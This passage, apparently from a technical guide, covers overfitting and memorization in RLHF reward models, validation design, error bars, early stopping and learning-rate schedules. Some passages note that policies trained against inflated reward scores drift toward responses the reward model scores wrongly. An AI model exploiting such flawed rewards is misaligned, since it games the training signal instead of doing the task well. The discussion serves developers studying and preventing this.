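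They differ because a network does not store a separate score for each response in a table. In data like Meta's, where annotators compare two responses at a time, nearly every response appears in just one pair, as arm 3 did. A table could learn nothing about unseen responses from such data, so its held-out accuracy would be 50%. Reward models do better because responses share features such as wording, length, tone and subject matter. An update on one pair changes weights that are also used to score thousands of others.

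Sharing features could speed up overfitting in two ways. A single visit to a pair can change its margin by much more than 0.01, because many weights move together. When the model fits a minority label, the change can also affect the scores of similar responses, whereas arm 3's inflated score stays with arm 3. If the bandit result carries over to networks, rare features probably play the role of rare arms, and nothing would limit the influence of a phrase or topic that occurs in only a few training pairs. This is a reasonable guess, but the theorems don't cover it.

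*Iterative Data Smoothing* provides some evidence against relying too heavily on the theory. The researchers designed a variant of their remedy that behaves better as the amount of data approaches infinity, but in preliminary experiments it performed worse than the original and also overfitted. They concluded that results for unlimited data may not reflect practice when a model has many parameters and comparatively little data. They also acknowledged that bias in the preference data, as well as variance, may contribute to overfitting.

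### Measuring memorization directly

The arguments so far predict that a reward model will memorize individual verdicts. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much it does so, pair by pair. Their measure is counterfactual memorization, which compares models that trained on a pair with otherwise similar models that didn't:

$$\text{CM}=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)\mid\text{pair in training set}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(m)\mid\text{pair left out}\big]$$

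Here $\sigma(m)$ is the probability a model gives to the recorded label. If models trained on a pair give its label an average probability of 0.95, and models that never saw the pair give it 0.60, the pair's counterfactual memorization is 0.35. If both groups average 0.95, the counterfactual memorization is zero, because the models could predict the label from the rest of the data. High training accuracy alone can't distinguish these two cases.

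The researchers trained the same reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of each data set, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of the other five. They split the data by user, so they never tested a model on a person whose other choices it had trained on. They started from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model. They trained it with LoRA, which adds small matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, so only about 2% of the parameters could change.

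The experiments used two collections of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM has 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 users, who scored responses from 21 different models on a scale from 1 to 100. The English part of the other collection, called COMMUNITY, has 137,000 pairs. For COMMUNITY, one model wrote four responses at a time and the user picked the best. Each choice makes three pairs, so the chosen response already appears three times in a single epoch.

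Validation loss and accuracy were both best after one epoch, but the researchers trained for three because they wanted to study memorization. By the end of the third, accuracy had fallen modestly, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on COMMUNITY. These are among the few published measurements of the harm extra epochs do to a reward model. They come from one small model trained at one learning rate, which stayed constant after a brief warm-up, so the first-epoch checkpoint had no final period of slower learning.

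The training loss shows when the memorization happens. On PRISM, it fell sharply at the start of each new epoch, while the average gradient size jumped. In the first epoch, the loss on each batch works like a validation loss because the model has not yet trained on those pairs. This stops being true when the second epoch begins. General improvement would lower the loss gradually, so a sudden drop at the boundary reflects what the model retained about individual pairs from one exposure. The pattern continued in five runs that the researchers extended to ten epochs.

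The drop shows that a single exposure can be enough for a model to memorize a pair, even with only 2% of the parameters free to change. It doesn't prove that memorizing caused the lower accuracy, since longer training could have caused both. Earlier research that Verhoeven and colleagues review mostly found that LoRA and similar methods lead to less memorization than full training at the same level of performance. A smaller repeat of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model produced slightly more memorization but broadly similar results.

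### Which pairs the models memorized

The weight $\sigma(-m)$ suggests that pairs the model ranks wrongly should affect training most. Some of Verhoeven and colleagues' findings agree with this. On unseen pairs, their models tended to favor responses that were longer or that complied with the request. In the PRISM pairs with the highest counterfactual memorization, the chosen response was instead brief, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorize pairs in which the user preferred a refusal. A model gets both kinds of pair wrong until it trains on them.

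Another finding seems to point the other way. The trained models gave more probability to the label when the user margin, the gap between the scores a person gave to the two responses, was larger. The margin's average contribution was much smaller on pairs left out of training, about a third as large on PRISM and a little under half as large on COMMUNITY. The researchers call this misallocated memorization. In their view, the models memorized pairs with a clear winner, while an ideal reward model would memorize close calls and handle obvious cases through general rules.

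The conflict arises partly because two different margins are involved. The gradient weight depends on the gap between the model's scores, and the user margin on the gap between a person's scores, so a comparison that is easy for a person may be hard for the model. On PRISM, performance on unseen pairs barely rose with the user margin, except at the extremes. Clear-cut pairs were therefore not much easier for the models than other pairs before training on them, and there was no reason for the loss to give them a small weight. This also casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that the models memorized cases they already handled well.

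The loss on PRISM also favored the clear-cut pairs by design. Verhoeven and colleagues adopted the offset from Llama 2, with values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 depending on the user margin. Subtracting it from the model's margin, as Llama 2's developers did, changes the weight to

$$\sigma(\text{offset}-m)$$

At a margin of 3, a pair with no offset has a weight of 0.05, and a clear-cut pair with an offset of 1 has a weight of 0.12. Training therefore pushes the clear-cut pair two and a half times as hard and gives it a wider margin. The offset could directly cause some of the link between user margin and memorization on PRISM. The paper's printed formula adds the offset instead of subtracting it, but the formula also subtracts the chosen response's score from itself, so it contains at least one misprint. If the training code did add the offset, the clear-cut pairs got smaller weights, and the finding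 would be harder to explain.

The offset doesn't explain the COMMUNITY results as easily. Users gave no scores there, and according to the main text the models had no direct access to a margin, although a sentence in the appendix seems to indicate that the loss included one. The researchers estimated the margins from cases in which several people had judged the same responses, so a large margin means that people agreed. When they disagreed, the training set could contain both verdicts on one pair, and no model can give a high probability to both. The 1,000 comparisons in the bandit keep a margin small in the same way. Such conflicting verdicts would make trained models look better on high-margin pairs even if the loss did not favor those pairs.

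Finally, a large weight doesn't guarantee a good final score. A pair whose label conflicts with the general pattern produces a large update each time it comes up, but updates on thousands of other pairs counteract it in between. A pair that fits the pattern needs less training to reach a wide margin. The two findings are compatible if exceptions account for much of the updating but the model still ends up most confident on the clear-cut pairs. The evidence can't show how much each explanation contributes, because the study reports associations and each estimate for unseen pairs rests on only five models.

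The models also memorized features of how the data was collected. On PRISM, the identity of the chatbot that wrote a response was the strongest predictor of memorization. On COMMUNITY, memorization was high for users with at most secondary education, nearly all of whom had joined in a second round of recruitment. Ordinary validation can miss such shortcuts because validation pairs from the same collection come from the same chatbots and recruitment rounds.

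### The same effect in click prediction

Models that predict whether people will click on an advertisement or product have a more severe version of this problem. Zhang, Sheng and colleagues studied it using data from Alibaba's advertising system in *Towards Understanding the Overfitting Phenomenon of Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2022). They measured the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked item above an unclicked one, a measure similar to held-out accuracy on preference pairs. This chance rose throughout the first epoch and fell abruptly as the second began. They contrast this with image recognition, where developers usually train for hundreds of epochs and overfitting sets in gradually.

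These models look up a short list of numbers, called an embedding, for every user attribute and item in the input. A small network then combines the embeddings into a prediction. Alibaba's test data had 10 million examples and 22 million different identifiers, and each item appeared as the candidate only 11 times on average. When Zhang and colleagues removed the item identifiers, the sudden drop disappeared, but the model's best performance also got worse. Changing the number of parameters made no clear difference, while optimizers that learn quickly made the drop more likely.

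They also found that the drop came mostly from further training of the network. When they froze the embeddings after one epoch and trained only the network, the drop appeared. When they froze the network and trained only the embeddings, the drop was much milder. Their explanation is that embeddings already trained on an example make its label easier to predict, and the network quickly adapts to this extra information, which is missing for new examples.

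Lettich and Gupta (2026), in *Beyond One Epoch*, express the idea in a model simple enough to solve. Suppose that an item has a true appeal with variance $\tau^2$, and that each label equals that appeal plus noise with variance $\nu^2$. The item's embedding is the average of its $N$ labels, so its error has variance $\Sigma=\nu^2/N$. The network multiplies the embedding by a number $w$ to make its prediction. The best values of $w$ for a new label and for a label that helped to form the average are

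$$w_{\text{new}}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\Sigma},\qquad w_{\text{repeated}}=1$$

When predicting a new label, the network should give less weight to an uncertain embedding, but for a repeated label it should give the embedding full weight ($w=1$), because the embedding already contains part of the answer. Using $w=1$ on new labels raises the average squared error by $\Sigma^2/(\tau^2+\Sigma)$. If both variances are 1, the increase is 0.5 for an item with one label and 0.011 for an item with nine. As in the bandit, most of the harm comes from rare items, but here it doesn't depend on scores growing without bound and can begin as soon as the second epoch does.

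This account probably fits reward models better than the bandit does. A reward model's final layer takes a hidden state as input, and one update on a pair moves the hidden states of its two responses in the direction of the label. In the second epoch, the final layer's input therefore already partly encodes the label it has to predict. The sharp drop in training loss on PRISM is consistent with this. The analogy is incomplete because a language model shares its weights across responses, unlike a click model, which has separate weights for each item. That may be why the accuracy of the PRISM and COMMUNITY models fell by only two or three points over two more epochs.

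Research on click models also includes experiments that remove the suspected cause, which the reward-model literature lacks. *Multi-Epoch Learning for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models* (2023) resets the embeddings at the start of each epoch, which erases what they hold about particular labels but keeps what the network has learned. Models trained this way for several epochs beat models trained for one. *EST* (2026) describes a production system that restores its embeddings to an earlier saved state before every epoch. The system gained 0.44% on a measure of ranking quality. *Adaptive Regularization for Large-Scale Sparse Feature Embedding Models* (2025) reports that a suitable penalty prevented the drop and improved results within the first epoch. When Lettich and Gupta penalized the network for relying on uncertain embeddings, four epochs gave a test loss 1.4% to 6.8% lower than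 one epoch of ordinary training.

In click prediction, the one-epoch limit came from a particular training method, and changing the method removed it. The same may be true of reward models, though a developer can't simply reset the weights that store the labels when those weights also store everything else the model has learned.

### Comparison with training on text

Training on text gives a language model much more information per example than preference data gives a reward model. In both pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers, the model learns to predict each token, so a 300-token answer supplies 300 targets. A preference pair of two such answers supplies one label, which carries at most one bit. The reward model can use all 600 tokens to recognize the pair and has only that label to memorize, which is much easier than memorizing an answer word for word.

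The InstructGPT results suggest a further difference between supervised models and reward models. The team's supervised models also overfitted after one epoch, by validation loss, but the team kept training them because further epochs improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. A supervised model can apparently become overconfident about exact wording and still write better answers. This kind of error matters more in a reward model, because its numerical scores are used directly, and training pushes the policy toward responses whose scores are too high.

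## Measuring overfitting and stopping in time

Developers can measure whether extra training harms their own reward model, but the effect may be small. Two more epochs lowered the held-out accuracy of Verhoeven and colleagues' models by only two or three points. Overlap between the training and validation data, or a small validation set, can hide a decline that small.

### Splitting the preference pairs

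Splitting the pairs at random often lets a model rank validation pairs correctly by remembering its training pairs. Suppose a labeler ranks three answers to a prompt in the order A, B, C, and the pair A–B lands in the training set and A–C in the validation set. A model that has memorized A as a winner ranks A–C correctly whether or not it can judge the answers. Its validation accuracy then rises as it memorizes more, so the developer trains for too long. Putting all pairs from the same prompt on the same side of the split prevents this.

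If the same annotators label both the training and validation sets, validation accuracy also doesn't show how far the model has adapted to their personal tastes. In the InstructGPT experiment with five groups of labelers, accuracy was 2.8 points lower for the group whose labels were left out of training. The team usually split its data by customer, which did not guard against this problem because customers supplied the prompts, while the same hired labelers could judge responses in both sets.

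Splitting by both prompt and annotator uses up a lot of data. If annotators are assigned to prompts at random and the developer holds out a tenth of each, 81% of the pairs are available for training and only 1% have both a new prompt and a new annotator. The other 18% fit neither set, but half of them combine a new prompt with an annotator from the training set and can serve as a second validation set. If the model does clearly better on that second set than on the 1%, it has adapted to its annotators.

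Merged data sets need a further check, because public collections often contain the same prompts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked for duplicates both within each source and across all of them. Ouyang and colleagues looked for prompts that began with the same long stretch of text, and kept at most 200 prompts from any customer. The search for duplicates has to come before the split, because otherwise one copy can go into the training set and the other into the validation set, with the same effect as a shared prompt.

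The usual test for near-duplicates is n-gram overlap, which checks whether two texts share a run of n consecutive words or tokens. Lambert describes a search with runs of eight for the open model Tülu 3. *Skywork-Reward-V2* started with runs of 13, and about 23% of the flagged examples were false alarms. Shorter runs catch more copies but also flag more unrelated text. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) therefore also requires the two prompts to share something specific, such as a quoted title or a named person. That filter removed only 27 of 12,999 training prompts. Tests like these miss paraphrases such as "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?" and "How can I remove red wine from my carpet?", which share no run longer than two words.

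When training prompts overlap with a public benchmark, the benchmark score may no longer measure performance on new material, even if the overlap doesn't inflate it. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that about 5,400 prompts in its collection of 80,000 pairs matched prompts in RewardBench, a public test for reward models. The team removed most of the matches and retrained. Surprisingly, the scores rose, from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. The team suspects that the removed pairs expressed different preferences from the ones RewardBench tests. However, the paper mentions early stopping only for the retrained models, so the change in data may not fully explain the rise.

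Finally, the developer should set aside a test set and not use it until every choice is final. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used the same 1,000 records of Reddit stories to check their reference judge, compare smaller judges and supply prompts for testing the policies. They caution that the results are therefore not independent. If those prompts happened to favor one kind of judge, every result would be biased in the same direction.

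### How many validation pairs

The standard error is the typical size of the error that comes from the chance selection of pairs. For a true accuracy of $p$ and $n$ independent pairs, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 pairs and 0.5 points with 10,000. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true accuracy. If a developer measures two checkpoints on separate sets of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference is about 2.0 points, so a true decline of two points is no larger than the typical noise.

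Scoring both checkpoints on the same pairs is more sensitive, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for language-model tests in general. Most pairs are either easy for both checkpoints or hard for both, so they cancel out in the subtraction. Only the disagreements count. If the first checkpoint alone is right on a share $b$ of the pairs, and the second alone on a share $c$, the accuracy falls by $b-c$, with a standard error of

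$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

For example, suppose only the first checkpoint is right on 60 of 1,000 pairs, and only the second is right on 40. The decline is again two points, but its standard error is now 1.0 point. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, assuming an accuracy near 70% and disagreement on 10% of pairs.

| Validation pairs | One accuracy | Difference, separate sets | Difference, same pairs |
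|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 4,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

With 1,000 shared pairs, a developer who acts only on declines of at least two standard errors would miss a true two-point decline about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 2,000 shared pairs, or about 8,200 pairs in each of two separate sets.

For models that write out answers, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reduces the error further by averaging over repeated answers to each question. That doesn't help with an ordinary reward model, which gives a pair the same margin every time.

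These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, and pairs from one ranking are not. Miller gives a correction for questions that come in clusters. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the corrected standard error was three times the simple one. If every cluster has $k$ pairs and the results within it have a correlation of $\rho$, the correction multiplies the standard error by

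$$\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. Even a correlation of 0.1 among them makes the standard error 2.1 times as large, so 10,000 such pairs provide only as much information as about 2,200 independent ones. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for paired and clustered comparisons, but it is also easy to average the difference within each prompt by hand and then treat each prompt as one observation.

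### When loss and accuracy disagree

Suppose that a checkpoint gives 70% of the validation pairs a margin of 1.5 and the other 30% a margin of −1.0. The validation loss is

$$0.7\times 0.201+0.3\times 1.313=0.535$$

A later checkpoint has tripled every margin, to 4.5 and −3.0. No margin has changed sign, so accuracy is still 70%. But the loss is now

$$0.7\times 0.011+0.3\times 3.049=0.922$$

which is worse than the 0.693 from guessing. A developer who watches only accuracy would see no change, while one who watches only loss might conclude that the model had lost most of what it knew.

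The later checkpoint ranks every response exactly as before, and dividing its scores by three brings the loss back to 0.535. This suggests a way to tell overconfidence from real damage. The developer finds the single multiplier for the margins that gives the lowest loss on half of the validation pairs, then applies it to the other half. If the loss there returns to its earlier level, the model has only become overconfident, but if it stays high, the model has become worse at telling good responses from bad ones. *WildReward* (2026) uses the same kind of split to check calibration, which is the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. It fits two constants on half of the data and reports an average mismatch of less than three percentage points on the rest.

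The more important measure depends on how the developer will use the scores. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores for one prompt, so held-out accuracy is the natural measure. Tripling every score would not change which response is selected.

Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the scores. Many developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as the InstructGPT team did. If $d$ is the amount of drift and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, tripling the scores gives

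$$3r-\beta d = 3\left(r-\frac{\beta}{3}\,d\right)$$

Tripling a reward model's scores has the same effect in reinforcement learning as cutting the KL penalty to a third, so the policy moves further towards responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. Some algorithms, such as GRPO, divide the scores by their spread within a group of responses to the same prompt. That cancels a uniform tripling, but it doesn't correct a few scores that have become much too high. Validation loss depends on the size of the scores, so for reinforcement learning it is a better first measure than accuracy, though accuracy is still useful alongside it.

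Some developers treat the margin between two responses' scores as a sign of confidence, for instance to discard doubtful labels. In the *WildReward* tests, about half the pairs had a margin above 0.2, and accuracy on those pairs was 87%. A threshold like this stops working if training inflates the margins on pairs the model ranks incorrectly, so validation loss matters for this use too.

Calibration alone is a poor way to choose a checkpoint. A reward model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish better responses from worse ones. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) reports this problem in image classifiers. In about 94% of runs on one data set, the checkpoint with the lowest calibration error was the starting point, before any training, and its accuracy on new kinds of images was 2.55%. Choosing by loss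 avoided the problem because loss penalizes both uninformative and overconfident predictions.

### How to stop early

A reward model may perform best before the first epoch ends, as the best step for Wang and colleagues' Bradley–Terry model suggests. Ten to twenty evaluations per epoch are enough to detect this. In a run of InstructGPT's length, with about 516 updates, that means one evaluation every 25 to 50 updates. Training on a pair takes roughly three times as much computation as scoring it, so with 40,000 training pairs and 2,000 validation pairs, each evaluation adds a little under 2% to the computation for an epoch. To reduce this, a developer can use a fixed sample of 500 validation pairs for routine evaluations and score the full validation set only at promising checkpoints.

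The usual stopping rule ends the run after a set number of evaluations, called the patience, without a new best result. With noisy measurements, a patience of one or two ends many runs too early. Waiting half an epoch is more sensible, though this is a rule of thumb and not an experimental result. For runs of one or two epochs, it is simpler to train to the end of the schedule, save a checkpoint at every evaluation and choose among them afterwards. This also avoids stopping at a plateau that would have ended once the learning rate came down.

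The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often beats the others by less than the noise in the measurement. A common statistical rule for such cases is to take the simplest model within one standard error of the best. Here that means the earliest checkpoint whose loss is at most one paired standard error above the minimum. An earlier checkpoint has had fewer chances to memorize labels, so it is a reasonable choice when the difference in loss is too small to measure reliably.

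The validation set should include examples from every source in the training data. For early stopping, the Skywork developers used a small validation set from Magpie, a group of datasets in which models wrote the prompts and responses and another reward model supplied the labels. Magpie accounted for about 73% of their selected pairs. The best stopping point for those pairs could be too early or too late for the rest, and a Magpie-only validation set wouldn't show this.

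The best of many measurements also overstates how good a checkpoint is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 70%, and any two disagree on 10% of the 1,000 pairs used to test them. The highest of the 20 measurements will average about 71.3%, so a developer who compares that peak with the final checkpoint will see a false decline of about 1.3 points on average. The false decline is smaller when neighboring checkpoints disagree less. To find out whether a second epoch did harm, developers should either decide in advance which checkpoints to compare, such as the ends of the first and second epochs, or find the peak on the validation set and repeat the comparison on the test set.

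All of these comparisons concern a single run. Another run with a different random initialization of the output layer and a different order of pairs may peak at a different point in training, so a developer who wants a general rule for a data set needs several runs.

### Patterns in the curves

A sudden drop in training loss at the start of an epoch, like the one Verhoeven and colleagues saw, is a sign that the model has memorized individual pairs. Logging software often averages the loss over many steps, which can blur the drop, so plotting the raw values is useful.

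A widening gap between training and validation performance is another sign, but the running training loss can't show it during the first epoch, when every pair is new. A better method is to score the same 1,000 training pairs at every evaluation, along with the validation pairs. The gap alone does not prove overfitting. If accuracy on the training pairs climbs from 74% to 93% while validation accuracy stays at 71%, the model has memorized a great deal but has not become worse at ranking new pairs.

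Growing margins on wrongly ranked validation pairs often explain a rising loss. In the tripling example, the wrong pairs supplied 74% of the loss at first and 99% later. To follow this over time, the developer should keep tracking the pairs that one early checkpoint ranked wrongly. Otherwise the group changes whenever a pair switches from wrong to right. Reading the fifty worst pairs also helps. If most of their labels look mistaken, the problem may be in the validation data. If the model keeps preferring long answers to better short ones, it has learned a shortcut.

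The next table shows what the two validation measures suggest together. It applies only to changes clearly larger than the paired standard error.

| Accuracy | Loss | Likely meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Falling | The model is still learning | Continue |
| Flat | Rising | The model is becoming overconfident | Rescale the scores or use an earlier checkpoint |
| Falling | Rising | The model is overfitting | Use an earlier checkpoint |
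| Rising | Rising | Rankings are improving, but the remaining errors are larger | Choose by how the scores will be used |
| Falling | Falling | Large errors are shrinking while close calls go wrong | Check the close calls, then choose by use |

### Does a better validation result give a better policy?

Validation loss is only a proxy for what developers want. For a supervised model, it measures the probability the model assigns to a particular human-written answer, while users care about the answers the model writes. InstructGPT's supervised models, for example, kept improving in human ratings after their validation loss began to rise, and Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version by its reward-model score on validation prompts.

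The corresponding test for a reward model is the quality of the policy trained against it. *RewardBench* (2024) still described the relationship between its benchmark results and the outcome of later training as unresolved. Experiments since then have given mixed answers.

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on preference data with different shares of the labels reversed. They treated each model in turn as the truth and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they measured the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved using the copy. The rank correlation between the copy's accuracy and this improvement (1 means identical rankings, 0 means no relationship) was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning with PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy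 could still produce policies of quite different quality.

Wen and colleagues' results also suggest which pairs to put in a validation set. For best-of-n sampling, accuracy was most informative when the chosen response was of medium quality and the rejected one was poor. For PPO, which changed the policy more, it was most informative when the chosen response was among the best and the rejected one was of medium quality. They got better predictions by using more responses per prompt, even with the same number of annotations. Taking the responses from the policy itself made no consistent difference.

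Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a weaker relationship. They trained four language models against each of 13 existing reward models and used a separate reward model to judge the results. The correlation between accuracy and improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. But with only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3. The earlier study's 90 combinations come from only ten models, so they are also less informative than 90 independent results would be. The true correlations in the two studies may be closer than the published ones.

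Shang and colleagues also explain why accuracy can mislead. Reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of responses that score above the policy's current average. If a reward model ranks two poor responses in the wrong order but scores both below that average, the policy moves away from both, so the mistake does little harm. They therefore designed a version of accuracy that ignores such mistakes, and it usually predicted the results better, though still weakly. A developer who suspects overfitting can similarly measure the share of validation pairs in which the rejected response scores above both the chosen one and the policy's average.

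The spread of the scores also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy alone does not determine how well a reward model trains a policy. According to Shang and colleagues, the paper shows that a policy learns slowly when the reward model gives the policy's responses nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them correctly. An overconfident late checkpoint could therefore train a policy faster than an earlier one with a lower validation loss, at least with an algorithm that doesn't rescale the scores. The policy would not end up better, because it would also sooner reach responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

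Most of this evidence compares different reward models, whereas early stopping means choosing among checkpoints from one run. Raychev and colleagues compared such checkpoints for judges that write out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories. One judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% over 300 training steps, but the checkpoint from step 250, with an accuracy of 79.2%, trained a better policy than the one from step 300. Repeated data is unlikely to be the cause, because 300 steps at the reported 16 prompts per step cover 4,800 prompts, and the training set had more than 20,000 pairs. Validation accuracy was still rising, so no stopping rule based on it would have picked the better checkpoint.

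This result needs confirmation because it comes from one experiment on creative writing, and the judges were not reward models with a single output. Another language model rated the policies, and its ratings are open to question. In one related run, 94% of the policy's stories at its highest-rated point had the same opening line. The researchers also used a second model to check whether judges that answer without reasoning train better policies, as the main ratings suggested. Policies trained with those judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too few to settle the matter.

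A validation set from the training source can also understate differences that matter later. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, compared two training methods. Their accuracy differed by 1.1 points (72.1% and 73.2%) on 8,000 held-out pairs from the training source, but by 6.4 points on a different data set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The study did not compare training lengths, but the same could happen with two checkpoints. A second validation set from an unfamiliar source is a simple precaution.

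For an important reward model, the developer can use validation loss and accuracy to narrow a run to two or three checkpoints and then test those directly. In a simple version, the policy writes 16 responses to each of several hundred new prompts, and each checkpoint picks its favorite. Where the picks differ, people choose between them without knowing which checkpoint made which pick. If they favor one checkpoint in 55% of 400 such cases, the result is two standard errors from an even split. This test doesn't cover everything that matters for reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* found, for example, that it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family. A developer who plans to use the reward model for reinforcement learning should therefore also train a policy briefly against each remaining checkpoint and have people compare the results.

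## Choosing the learning rate and the number of epochs

A second epoch doubles the number of updates, but developers can also change a reward model more by raising the learning rate or using smaller batches. An experiment that varies only the number of epochs can't show whether the repeated pairs or the extra training made the difference.

### How far the weights move

Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Each update therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the scale of the loss. Some of these moves cancel, so the learning rates added up over the whole run give a rough ceiling on how far a weight travels:

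$$S=\frac{E\,N}{B}\cdot\eta\cdot c$$

Here $E$ is the number of epochs, $N$ the number of pairs, $B$ the number of pairs per update and $\eta$ the peak learning rate. The factor $c$ is the average learning rate divided by the peak. It is 1 for a constant rate, 0.5 for a cosine curve that falls to zero and 0.55 for one that falls to 10% of the peak. The InstructGPT reward model was trained for 516 updates at a peak of 9 × 10⁻⁶, so its summed learning rate was about 0.0026.

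Doubling either the number of epochs or the learning rate doubles $S$, but only doubling the epochs repeats pairs. Halving the batch size also doubles $S$, although smaller batches give noisier gradients, so more of the updates cancel each other.

For one epoch on a given data set, $S$ depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. In *SmolTulu*, Alrashed (2024) trained two small reward models. The first used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 4, and the second used 7.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 8, so the first model's ratio was 107 times the second's. On the chat questions in RewardBench, the first model scored 94.1 and the second 83.5. The second had probably learned too little from its data, and more epochs might have helped it. A developer who started with the second model's settings could easily conclude that reward models need several epochs.

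### Why the schedule matters

On a cosine schedule that falls to zero over $T$ updates, the learning rate at update $t$ is

$$\eta_t=\frac{\eta}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

Planning more epochs makes $T$ larger, which changes the learning rate in the first epoch too. The table ignores the short warm-up.

| Planned epochs | Rate at end of epoch 1, share of peak | Average rate in epoch 1, share of peak | Share of the run's summed rate in each epoch |
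|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% | 82%, 18% |
| 3 | 75% | 91% | 61%, 33%, 6% |

After the first epoch of a three-epoch run, the learning rate is still at 75% of its peak, and the sum of the learning rates over its steps is 1.8 times that of a finished one-epoch run. Low rates at the end of a run usually improve validation loss, because the randomness of individual batches disturbs the weights less. The first checkpoint has not had this benefit, so it may well be worse than a finished one-epoch model. A developer who compares the three checkpoints would then credit the later epochs with an improvement that came from the falling learning rate.

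Under this schedule, the third epoch accounts for only 6% of the summed learning rate, so a flat validation curve during that epoch doesn't show that a third pass is harmless.

The simplest remedy is to compare finished runs of different lengths, each with a learning-rate schedule that spans the whole run. Another method uses less compute. The developer keeps the learning rate constant in a single long run, starts a short branch near the end of each epoch in which the rate falls to zero, and compares the models at the ends of the branches.

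### Separating repetition from length

A developer can test the effect of repetition by training once on all the pairs and twice on a random half of them. Both runs then have the same number of updates and can use the same schedule. With 64,000 pairs and a batch size of 64, the runs look like this, together with a shorter one for reference:

| Run | Distinct pairs | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
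| Half, once | 32,000 | 1 | 500 |
| Half, twice | 32,000 | 2 | 1,000 |
| All, once | 64,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

The gap between the last two runs measures how much better new pairs are than repeated ones. Suppose the three runs reach accuracies of 69%, 70% and 72%. Repeated pairs added one point and new pairs added three, so repetition helped but was a poor substitute for more data. If the results are 69%, 68% and 72%, repetition made the model worse. Longer training alone can't explain the drop, because the same number of updates on new pairs improved the model.

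The developer should split the data by prompt and can repeat the test with the other half. The result applies to 32,000 pairs, so the developer still needs a two-epoch run on all 64,000 to decide about the full data set. None of the sweeps described below included the half-data comparison.

### The RewardBench 2 sweep

*RewardBench 2* has the most detailed recent test of training length. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five domains, the reward model has to give the best of four responses the highest score, so random guessing gets 25%. The sixth, Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. It tests whether a model scores every right answer above every wrong one without scoring one right answer much higher than another. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

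The team trained the supervised version of Tülu 3, an open chat model with 8 billion weights, on 270,000 pairs that GPT-4o had labeled, using three learning rates. At the middle rate, it also tried the 80,000 Skywork pairs and a different starting model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. The table gives the average scores.

| Starting model | Training pairs | Learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
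| Tülu | Tülu | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tülu | Tülu | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tülu | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen | Tülu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

On the Tülu pairs, a second epoch improved the Tülu model by about three points at the two lower learning rates and worsened it by about three at the highest. Training for three epochs never beat the better of the one-epoch and two-epoch runs, and the team dropped three-epoch runs from its later experiments.

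The gains of 1.1 and 0.3 points in the last two rows are too small to interpret. Two models that the paper lists with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, and the limited number of prompts gives each average a standard error of roughly 1.3 points.

The nine runs on the Tülu pairs can also be compared by the learning rate summed over all training steps, a rough measure of how far the weights move in total. If batch size and type of schedule were the same in every run, this sum is proportional to the learning rate times the number of epochs. The next table sorts the runs by that product, in units of 10⁻⁶.

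| Rate × epochs | Settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 1 epoch | 57.2 |
| 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 2 epochs | 60.1 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 epochs | 60.0 |
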